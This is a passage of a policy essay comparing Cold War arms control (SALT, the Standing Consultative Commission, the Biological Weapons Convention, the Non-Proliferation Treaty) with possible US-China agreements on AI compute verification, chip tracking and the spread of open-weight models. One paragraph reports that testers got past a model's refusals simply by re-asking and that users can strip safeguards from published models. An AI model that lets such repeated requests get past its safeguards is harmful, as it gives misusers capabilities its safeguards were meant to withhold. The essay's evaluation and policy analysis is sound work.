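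The promise not to use concealment had a large exception, since neither side had to change its existing construction practices. In 1975 the Americans complained that Soviet shipyards were covering the hulls of missile submarines, and the Soviets replied that they had always done so and that American yards did too.

Some checking depended on intercepting the measurements that missiles radio to their engineers during test flights. SALT II let each government encrypt these signals unless doing so impeded verification. The treaty did not specify who would decide whether encryption impeded verification, and the Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule.

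### Rules that made missiles countable

Satellites could not see inside a missile, so SALT II counted launchers by missile type. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* contains the treaty text with these counting rules.

At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like silos for multiple-warhead missiles, so SALT II counted them all as multiple-warhead silos. In flight tests, it counted each manoeuvre a missile made to aim and release a warhead, whether or not it released one. A missile that made ten such manoeuvres therefore counted as having ten warheads.

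Aircraft needed different rules, because the same airframe can carry bombs or fuel. The treaty exempted an aircraft only if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The US Air Force added a rounded fairing at the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could tell them from other B-52Gs.

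These rules overcounted weapons by design. An ambiguous weapon counted against a government's quota, so the government had a reason to remove the ambiguity itself.

The two governments also declared their numbers to each other and agreed to update them at every session of a joint commission. Either government could declare a false figure, but doing so would be risky because the other had its own count.

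### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty called for a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) to deal with questions about compliance, including situations that "may be considered ambiguous", and the two governments set it up in December 1972. The SCC's regulations have only nine short paragraphs. An American and a Soviet commissioner took turns chairing sessions, could write to each other between meetings, and could bring any experts they wanted. They kept the proceedings private unless both agreed to publish.

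Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, defended the privacy rule in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He called the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) a "silent service" and said confidentiality had made its exchanges fairly candid, though he conceded that it conflicted with the American preference for openness. The administration told selected congressional committees about any specific understandings the SCC reached.

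By September 1979 the SCC had held fifteen sessions. Besides hearing complaints, it had written the procedures for dismantling surplus launchers and missile defences, carried out the first five-year review of the ABM Treaty, and negotiated a protocol to speed up the urgent notices that the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement required.

A complaint went through several stages in Washington before it reached the SCC. *SALT Compliance* (Connor, 1976) conveys President Ford's approval of a Pentagon paper that describes these stages. Intelligence analysts first compared what they had seen with the treaty text. An interagency working group then decided whether there was a real question of compliance, and a senior panel considered the serious or disputed cases. The President decided in every case whether to raise the matter with Moscow.

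The SCC settled one dispute over a radar. In 1973, during Soviet missile tests, American sensors picked up a signal like that of the radar used with the SA-5, an anti-aircraft system. The ABM Treaty forbade testing such equipment against long-range missiles. By early 1975 the Americans were reasonably confident that the radar was tracking missiles in flight, and they raised the matter that February. The Soviet side replied that it was using the radar only to take measurements at the test range, which the treaty allowed. The signals stopped around then, and in late April the American commissioner said he was willing to close the matter.

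The Americans never learned what the radar was for. According to the Pentagon paper, it may have been taking measurements, or Soviet engineers may have been collecting data for a new defence system. The Standing Consultative Commission stopped the activity without establishing its purpose, which was probably enough for a treaty that regulated conduct.

The Soviet Union also complained that American shelters over Minuteman silos hid them from its satellites. American crews had used shelters during construction work since 1962, including eight of a new design from 1972. The Americans answered that the shelters protected curing concrete from the weather, and the dispute was still open in January 1976. SALT II later banned silo shelters that impeded verification. It also settled a Soviet complaint about 177 abandoned American launchers by stating that they did not count toward the treaty's limits.

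The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much harder case. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from any border and facing across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's periphery, facing outward. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. The Standing Consultative Commission could not resolve the dispute, and in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

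American satellites found the radar years before it could work, so better evidence would hardly have helped. The SCC could not punish anyone, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, and the Soviet leadership defended the radar until Gorbachev changed course. The SCC was also weaker by then. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* finds that the Reagan administration heavily played down its role between 1981 and 1985, while accusations of cheating made in the press made useful talks harder. Critics also had a case against quiet diplomacy. Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that judging Soviet conduct by the letter of the agreements can be self-defeating if Washington ignores the politics around them.

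### How much checking a rival will accept

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes rivals' failure to agree to arm less, even when both would save money, to the problem of monitoring. Neither side will hold back unless it can see that the other is holding back too. But monitoring that shows a state is complying also reveals other things about its forces, some of which would help an enemy attack them. Rivals can therefore agree only if some level of monitoring shows each side that the other is complying without leaving either too exposed to attack.

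After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq had reason to fear that UN weapons inspectors would also reveal how to attack it, and American intelligence did use the inspections to spy on his security services.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each side would gain 20 units from a limit but lose 100 if its rival cheated unnoticed.

| What the monitors may see | Chance of unnoticed cheating | Expected loss from cheating | Loss from exposed secrets | Net result |
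|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what satellites show | 30% | 30 | 0 | −10 |
| Satellite images and chip counts | 10% | 10 | 4 | +6 |
| All of that, plus code and weights | 2% | 2 | 30 | −12 |

Only the middle level is worth having. If chip counts exposed secrets worth 12 instead of 4, the middle row would fall to −2 and no level would be worth having, even though both sides would still prefer a limit to a race.

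Silos were close to ideal for verification because each side already knew where the other's were, so counting them gave away almost nothing. A government could also count submarines in port without learning where they hid at sea. Missiles on trucks were much harder to verify because they survive by hiding, and anyone able to count them could also help target them. A protocol to SALT II postponed this problem by forbidding either side to deploy them before the end of 1981.

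Instruments can sometimes confirm compliance without revealing anything else. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told apart two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors could identify a missile without opening it by measuring the neutrons coming from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI has no comparable measurement yet, because methods for examining the inside of a model are not mature enough to give evidence that all experts would accept.

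The location of a large AI data centre is already public, so it is easy to confirm, but a detailed plan of the centre's cooling and power supply would help a saboteur. Barnett and Scher note that the deterrence by threat of sabotage proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would be stable only if each side had a clear view of the other's projects, so the information that reassures a treaty partner could also guide an attack.

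The more serious risk of inspection is that an inspector could steal a model by copying its weights, whereas a Soviet inspector could not have acquired an American warhead's explosive power by looking at it.

### What outsiders can see of a data centre

The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, building permits and company statements, and can estimate a site's power use partly from its cooling equipment. In September 2026 it ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. At about a kilowatt per chip, that could power about 950,000 H100s.

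Neither side could build a data centre of about a gigawatt in secret. The shortest planned construction time is 12 months, according to Finke, citing Epoch AI, so satellites would pass over the site many times before it opened.

Satellite images of a data center reveal little about whether its owner is complying with a limit on training. If each chip manages 10¹⁵ operations a second, a site the size of Colossus 2 would reach the strictest limit in recent proposals, 10²⁴ operations, in under twenty minutes, and the loosest, 10²⁷, in about twelve days. Satellite images couldn't distinguish those days from the rest of the year, when the site might be doing permitted work.

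By contrast, satellites may not pick out smaller sites at all. The table shows, under the same assumptions, how large a site would have to be to reach each limit in one year.

| Limit on one training run | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | about 32 | 0.03 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | about 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | about 3,200 | 3 megawatts |
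| 10²⁷ operations | about 32,000 | 32 megawatts |

A 32-megawatt site is a large industrial building with its own heavy power connection, and an analyst has a fair chance of finding it. A 0.3-megawatt site could fit inside an ordinary office block. National technical means could therefore support a high limit reasonably well but could hardly support a low one, and useful limits have to fall as training methods improve. Barnett and Scher similarly think outsiders can probably see a good deal while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

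### Chip records, reporting by chips, and inspectors

A register of chips would help with sites too small to see. A handful of companies design and make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, so a record of each chip from the factory onwards is possible in principle, but public research is still far from producing one. The count by Koopmanschap and Barten leaves 4.5 million frontier chips without a known owner, enough for about 140 clusters of the largest size in the table. Most of these chips are presumably doing ordinary work for owners the sellers could name, but verifying a treaty would require those names.

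Each side could also check data from the other's chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that estimates which country a chip is in from how long its messages take to reach the company's servers. Some Nvidia chips can already produce a signed statement of the software they are running. These features protect customers and help catch smugglers, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a government that owns the chips and can take them apart.

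Beijing has reason to distrust tools that track AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in chips sold to China, which the company denied installing. Chinese officials see tracking software from an American company as a way for Americans to gain access to Chinese computers. A treaty would probably need tracking devices that engineers from both countries had designed together and tested for security flaws.

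Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how a computing cluster has been used. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and the developer would keep enough records to show how it got from each snapshot to the next. An inspector could then have a few randomly chosen stretches of training rerun. If the results match, the records are probably accurate. To protect secrets, the rerun could take place on a machine that both sides trust and that reports only whether the results match. If a company had falsified 5 per cent of its records, fifty random checks would catch at least one false entry 92 per cent of the time.

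This method tests only the work that a company declares, so inspectors would also have to check whether that work accounts for all the chips' time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in thirty days. If the records account for 96 per cent of that, the rest is about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Chips break down and sit idle, so a 4 per cent gap would not prove a violation, but it could conceal a whole training run.

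In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an early assessment of the whole problem, Mauricio Baker concluded that, with preparation, the difficulties he could foresee would be no greater than those nuclear arms control had managed. Engineers would need to develop affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Governments would need to set up an incomplete system early, with the authority to close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. His conclusion applies chiefly to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, so it is weakest for the small sites in the table.

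*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. According to the paper, engineers have yet to build or test many of these technologies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) compares several possible agreements and how each could be checked, because states' ability to check an agreement may determine whether they sign it.

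*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies more on inspectors. MIRI accepts that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but argues that access can often make up for their absence. Inspectors on site can read serial numbers, look for undeclared cables and talk to night-shift staff. MIRI is right that this would work sooner than new hardware, but it brings back the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because an inspector close enough to count the chips may also learn things the host wants to protect.

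| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and power connections | Where large sites are, and roughly how big | In use by private researchers |
| Sales and ownership records | Who holds the chips | Partial; no shared register |
| Location reports and signed software statements | Which country a chip is in and what it is running | Built for commercial use, unproven against a hostile owner |
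| Rerunning samples of a training run | Whether declared work is genuine | Small-scale experiments |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' time | Mostly proposals |
| Inspectors | Chip numbers, cabling, staff accounts | Routine in nuclear agreements; untried between rivals on AI |

Détente's counting rules suggest an easier way to check some sites. An agreement could count every hall of chips with fast internal connections as a training site, whatever its stated purpose, just as SALT II counted every silo at Pervomaysk. A company that only wanted to answer customers' questions could then connect its chips in small separate groups, and an inspector could confirm this from the cabling without seeing any code. Like the converted tankers, the hall would be visibly unsuited to the prohibited use. The rule would be easier to enforce against training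 than against running a dangerous model, because small groups of chips are enough to run one.

### What stays hidden

None of these methods shows the purpose of a computation very well. The same training run could teach a model to find software flaws so that a company can repair them or so that an army can exploit them. The Americans could judge the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar from its position and the direction it faced, but a data centre's location would not reveal what its computations are for. To check rules about purpose, inspectors would have to rely on documents and staff, and a government can falsify documents and coach staff.

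Copies of a model are even harder to track. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. A government could delete a banned model in front of inspectors and keep another copy. SALT had no comparable problem, because replacing a dismantled silo took months of digging. Signing a rule that depends on a rival having destroyed its weights is probably unwise. A rule about where large models may run is easier to check, because chips are physical objects.

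### An AI commission's first year

Washington and Beijing have not agreed on any numerical limit, so an AI commission would have no ceilings to enforce at first. It could begin with the incident channel, settling the form of an AI warning and who must acknowledge it. The Standing Consultative Commission's work on urgent notices under the 1971 US-Soviet agreement is a useful precedent, because the commissioners made an existing agreement faster to use.

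The commissioners' second job would be to compare lists of AI data centres. Each government would declare its sites above, say, 100 megawatts, and the other would check the list against its own satellite images. The first disputes would probably be over sites that one side calls cryptocurrency mines and the other suspects are AI data centres. The owner might show photographs of the machines, or the commissioners might agree on visible features that distinguish the two.

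The two sides would also need to decide what counts as concealment. Every data centre has a roof, so under the 1972 standard roofs would be existing practice and neither side could object to them. Cooling equipment and power lines usually stand in the open, so if one side began covering them, the other would have reason to ask why. The promise not to interfere with national technical means would need an equivalent for networks, under which neither side would tamper with a monitoring device or use one to get into the other's computers.

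The commission could also run a trial in which each side supplies a small cluster of older chips that it could expose with little risk, fits a monitoring device to it, and invites the other's engineers to defeat the device. Both sides would learn whether the technology works before anything depended on it, and the people who would have to trust Baker's first preparation would finally get to test some of it.

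The commissioners would inevitably receive complaints. American officials already accuse Chinese firms of copying American models, and Chinese officials object to American chip controls. The commissioners would have to refuse most of these complaints as outside their remit, or the disputes would crowd out their other work. They should also expect slow progress, since the SCC took about eighteen months after its creation to agree its first procedures, which covered only how to dismantle launchers and missile defences.

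## Dual-use technology that spreads to third parties

Even if two governments could check each other perfectly, they would still face two difficulties with AI that the SALT negotiators largely escaped. AI is dual-use, meaning peaceful and military work look much alike, so a country can prepare a weapon in plain view. AI also spreads, so states and groups that never signed an agreement can acquire what the signatories gave up. Better inspections might help with dual use but would not stop a third country from training its own model, while an export ban might slow the spread without showing Washington what Chinese engineers are doing with the chips they already have.

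### When military and civilian versions look alike

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, yet governments have managed to limit warships, aircraft and missiles. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, tries to explain why dual use wrecks some agreements and not others. It rates 24 military technologies on two scales and compares the ratings with each technology's arms control history.

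*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. It depends on what the two look like, whether engineers develop them the same way, how their owners deploy them, and how fast they can convert one into the other. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and how cheaply they can add more of it.

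When the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, each side needs closer inspections to catch cheating. When a technology is widespread, close inspections reveal more, because inspectors who examine one type of drone may learn how the host builds all its drones. Either problem alone is usually manageable, but together they can rule out any inspection that is thorough enough to catch cheating without revealing too much.

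| | Military version easy to recognise | Military version hard to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow use** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Nuclear material: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| **Wide use** | Warships and aircraft: agreements checked mostly from outside or by limited inspections | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, spacecraft since 1970: no agreements |

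Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in the 1960s partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and satellites, so the United States demanded inspections of both. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles sat in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and SALT became possible. Better reconnaissance satellites helped too, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the growing difference between the two kinds of rocket mattered in its own right.

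In 1978 and 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, then still under development, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it.

The researchers assigned the ratings themselves and deliberately left politics out. Governments may also have wanted cyber weapons and drones too much to ban them, however well inspectors could have verified a ban. But the anti-satellite talks stalled while the same two governments were completing SALT II, so a poor political climate does not easily explain that failure.

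### Where AI falls on the two scales

Vaynman and Volpe left AI out of their 24 technologies because they excluded those that only improve other weapons. They discuss it only in their conclusion, where they predict that it will fall into the worst group, the "dead zone". Their criteria mostly support this prediction. As Dodge and Hochberg pointed out, one model can do both peaceful and hostile work without any visible change. A user can switch it from one to the other just by giving it new instructions.

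AI is also widely integrated, and adding more of it is cheap. In hacking tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, on the tasks that both models solved every time (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026).

Satellites can show a data centre's size but not its purpose, so a limit on size would be easier to verify than a ban on military AI. Governments could also agree to make permitted and prohibited uses visibly different, as SALT II did by requiring the Soviet Union to modify its tankers so they could be distinguished from bombers. For example, they might allow models trained for advanced biology to run only at listed sites. This would depend on developers keeping the weights from leaking.

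For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they possess, because outsiders can see the effects of an action without inspecting anything. They concede that other states can then respond only after the damage is done. The history of biological weapons suggests that even the effects can be hard to interpret.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

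In November 1969 President Nixon renounced American biological weapons without asking for anything in return, partly because his advisers doubted the weapons' military value. Moscow had wanted to negotiate on chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to separate them. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, about six weeks before the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I.

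The Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to make or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", rather than banning particular germs. The drafters had little choice, since a laboratory that makes an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax. But the same tank of bacteria can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. The Convention has no inspectors, so a government that suspects cheating can only raise the matter with the other members or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

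The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially worked on medicines and vaccines but secretly developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the wider programme. Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he toured American sites in 1991 and saw no sign of it. Without inspections, neither government had a reliable way to check whether the other was complying.

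In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, which was plausible because people do catch anthrax that way. Washington raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980, but American specialists disagreed about the cause. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat explanation credible, then mapped where the victims had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

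For thirteen years after a fatal accident in a large city, it remained unclear whether a signatory was breaking the treaty. The victims were Soviet citizens, and the KGB had taken the hospital records. AI accidents may be easier to investigate when the victims are abroad. If an agent breaks into a foreign company, that company can examine its own machines because the suspected government does not control it, although the agent may have altered some of the evidence.

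Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention between 1995 and 2001. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would expose defence and company secrets without reliably detecting violations. Vaynman and Volpe describe these two constraints. A treaty that banned "offensive" AI and allowed everything else would probably face both, and it would have a weaker taboo behind it because few people object to AI as they do to plague.

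### How the superpowers slowed the spread of the bomb

Nuclear technology is also dual-use. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, and American intelligence warned in 1963 that the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme were hardly distinguishable from peaceful work. Governments still accepted inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the narrow use of nuclear technology, since a visitor to a reactor learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft. West German officials complained in 1967 that the Soviet Union might use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

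Both superpowers had reasons to fear the spread of nuclear weapons. Moscow had helped China's nuclear programme in the 1950s, but the two countries then quarrelled, and China tested a weapon in 1964. Moscow was also determined to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. In 1963 Kennedy warned that fifteen to twenty-five states might have the bomb in the 1970s. In August 1967, while Americans were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam, the two governments submitted identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

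The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them for the time being, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, accepted inspections of their nuclear material, and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

India did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Dodge and Hochberg see the civilian nuclear programmes that began with President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace speech as a warning for AI, because technology and trained people from them sometimes ended up in weapons programmes. India's test supports their view.

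In 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting quietly in London to tighten the rules on nuclear exports. No country wanted to insist on strict safeguards alone, because it could lose sales to a rival that asked for less. The group drew up a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that members would sell only under international inspection, and agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. France took part even though it had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

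The superpowers also cooperated over individual countries. In August 1977 Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, Western governments protested, and no test took place. This may be the best détente precedent for the arrangement officials discussed in September 2026, in which one government would warn the other about a rogue AI system in a third country.

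### Why it worked for uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, could be enough for one bomb. Making that much takes large, specialised plants, which few countries could build or sell in the 1970s. Inspectors can weigh and measure the material. Most importantly, a country that buys a kilogram cannot copy it to get more.

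The system controlled designs much less well, because they can be copied. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. Still, nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, although the treaty is only part of the reason.

A model's weights are much more like A. Q. Khan's centrifuge drawings than like plutonium, because anyone who has one copy can make a thousand. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, makes a similar point and therefore expects a moral taboo alone to be a weaker safeguard for AI than for nuclear weapons. Like others before him, he also recommends that governments track the chips. The NPT took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force, ten times as long as SALT I, and even SALT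 I was slow compared with the pace of AI.

A suppliers' group for chips would address only part of the problem. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a country that cannot buy them cannot easily train one, but running a model someone else has published takes far fewer. In AISI's longest attack simulations, a full run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.19 at the developer's advertised prices.

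China's position would also differ from the Soviet Union's. The Soviet Union joined the London talks on nuclear exports as a supplier with its own uranium and reactors, and the rules mainly restricted other countries. China is the main target of American restrictions on advanced AI chips. It would be unlikely to enforce a system whose first effect is to keep chips out of China, so the United States would probably have to ease its own controls before asking China to help restrict exports to other countries.

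### How far the followers trail

Open-weight models give a rough measure of diffusion, because anyone with the hardware can use them. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the best model of any kind from 1 January to 28 May 2026, compared with three months in a previous study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

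The researchers count an open model as level with an older model unless the older one scores higher by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher than the older one, the lag grows to six months. For example, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That beat OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, at 150.0, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025, at 153.5. On the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind.

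The true gap may be larger. Companies sometimes don't release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would put the lag nearer eight months than four. Interconnects adds that standard tests leave out the coding software that developers train their models to use.

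The figures for hacking ability matter more for security.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two open models from 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

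AISI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in two ways. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a harder test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that these models could break into a well-protected company.

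Open models' lag behind closed models on hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but it may not keep shrinking. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed well below the newest closed models on preliminary hacking tests. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag is also near the upper end of AISI's range, though the two groups used different tests.

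Users can also remove the safeguards from a published model. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

These figures mostly measure the gap between American and Chinese companies, because Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models. Countries outside a US–China agreement are further behind in the models they can train themselves, but they can download the best open-weight model.

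### If the two leaders stop

Suppose that both governments halt all development of more capable models and that the halt works. Suppose also that outsiders have the best open-weight models and can improve them, so they start four months behind. They would catch up in four months at the leaders' former speed, or in eight months at half that speed. In general, followers who start *L* months behind and advance at a fraction *r* of the leaders' former speed catch up after *L*/*r* months.

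The halt does not become worthless then, because its purpose may be to delay some dangerous ability that nobody has yet. Suppose the leaders would have reached that ability *G* months after the halt began. The followers have *G* + *L* months of progress to make, so they arrive after (*G* + *L*)/*r* months. The delay is the difference:

delay = (*G* + *L*)/*r* − *G*

If *r* is 1, the delay is just *L*, no matter how far away the ability is. Two great powers would have stopped their most important industry to postpone the danger by four months. The ability in the table was 12 months away for the leaders.

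| Starting lag | Followers' speed | Months until they draw level | Delay in reaching the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Same as the leaders' | 4 | 4 months |
| 4 months | Half | 8 | 20 months |
| 4 months | A quarter | 16 | 52 months |
| 7 months | Same as the leaders' | 7 | 7 months |
| 7 months | Half | 14 | 26 months |
| 7 months | A quarter | 28 | 64 months |

The followers' speed matters more than the length of their lag, and it is much less certain. They would probably slow down under an agreement, because they now learn from the leaders by reading their papers, training on their models' output and knowing which approaches have worked. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in the United States and China. An agreement that Beijing enforced would also bind the developers of the best open-weight models, so outsiders would get no new Chinese models to build on.

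Other effects would help the followers advance. Researchers and investors in California or Hangzhou whose work the agreement had stopped could move to a country outside it, and the chance to take first place would be a strong incentive for that country's government.

Followers might also change speed, keeping the old pace for four months while they absorb what the leaders have already published, then slowing to a quarter of it once they have nobody to copy. The ability in the example would then arrive after 52 months instead of 12. The leaders would lose their advantage in four months, but the halt would delay the danger by 40. Both governments might well abandon the halt anyway, because they would easily see that they had lost their lead but not that the danger had been delayed.

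The terms for leaving would make this worse. If a government waited until a follower caught up and then gave the four months' notice in Finke's plan, a follower working at full speed would be four months ahead before the government could respond. With the six months' notice in the SALT agreements, the follower would be six months ahead.

A halt would also end defenders' head start over attackers. AISI treats the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ones. Defenders keep this advantage while the leaders keep advancing, but after a halt they would lose it once the followers caught up. The two governments would therefore need to use the remaining months to repair as much software as possible.

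### Shared interest or pointless deal

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and Grace Werner argue in *America First Meets Safety First* (2025) that the spread of AI gives Washington and Beijing a reason to cooperate. They think each advance by either country makes it easier for others to build similar systems, which someone might use to design and release a new pathogen. They do not think the United States can keep China from powerful AI indefinitely, so it will need China's help against such misuse. As a precedent, they cite the United States and the Soviet Union, which competed to sell nuclear reactors while jointly supporting non-proliferation.

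Dodge and Hochberg draw the opposite lesson, expecting rules to slow the United States, which would obey them, and help China, which they say would cheat and catch up. They think international frameworks for dual-use technology tend to spread it to countries that want weapons. They want the United States and its allies to deny chips and know-how to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. But denying chips does not restrict access to models that anyone can already download. The most capable of those are Chinese, so only Beijing can address part of the problem.

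Diffusion makes a mutual halt much less attractive unless the followers also slow down a great deal, but it makes an agreement about what the two leaders pass on to everyone else more valuable. The NPT was such an agreement. It let both superpowers keep their own weapons, a privilege many countries resented. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread, and that they doubt AI has reached that point.

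Beijing's interest in limiting the spread of AI is less clear than Moscow's was in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union lost little by keeping bomb material to itself, whereas Chinese companies win users around the world by publishing their models. But criminals can use a published model such as GLM-5.2 against a Chinese hospital as easily as against an American one.

A modest agreement could use the lag rather than try to end it. The two governments could agree that no company under their control will publish the weights of a model that scores above a set level on hacking or biology tests until defenders in both countries have had several months to prepare. Secret tests and tampered scores would still be possible, but because weights are published openly, each side could see at once when the other had released a model and could test it. The rule would avoid much of the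 inspection problem that makes AI a dead-zone technology.

It would not bind developers elsewhere, and within a year or two some of them might have models above the threshold. The London group is a possible model for bringing them in. It began with seven suppliers, including one that had refused the main treaty, and grew from there. Washington would also have to change its practice. According to The Next Web, its voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking risks so far covers certain closed models but no open-source ones.

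## Private companies as the holders of the technology

A rule about publishing model weights would have to bind the companies that own them. Détente agreements seldom had to bind private companies. Private firms built many of the American weapons, such as Boeing's Minuteman missile and Lockheed's Poseidon, but the government ordered and owned them and put its own officers in charge of launching them. To keep his promise to build no more silos, Nixon only had to stop ordering them. AI companies decide what to train, keep the finished models on their own or rented machines, and run them for customers or in their own tests. Company control changes who can make a promise to a rival, who first learns of an accident, and who takes the blame.

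### Who can make a promise

A president can order a navy captain to stay clear of Soviet ships, but needs authority from Congress to make a company delay a model. The 2023 executive order on reporting training runs relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Any promise to Beijing that depended on that order would have lapsed when Trump revoked the order.

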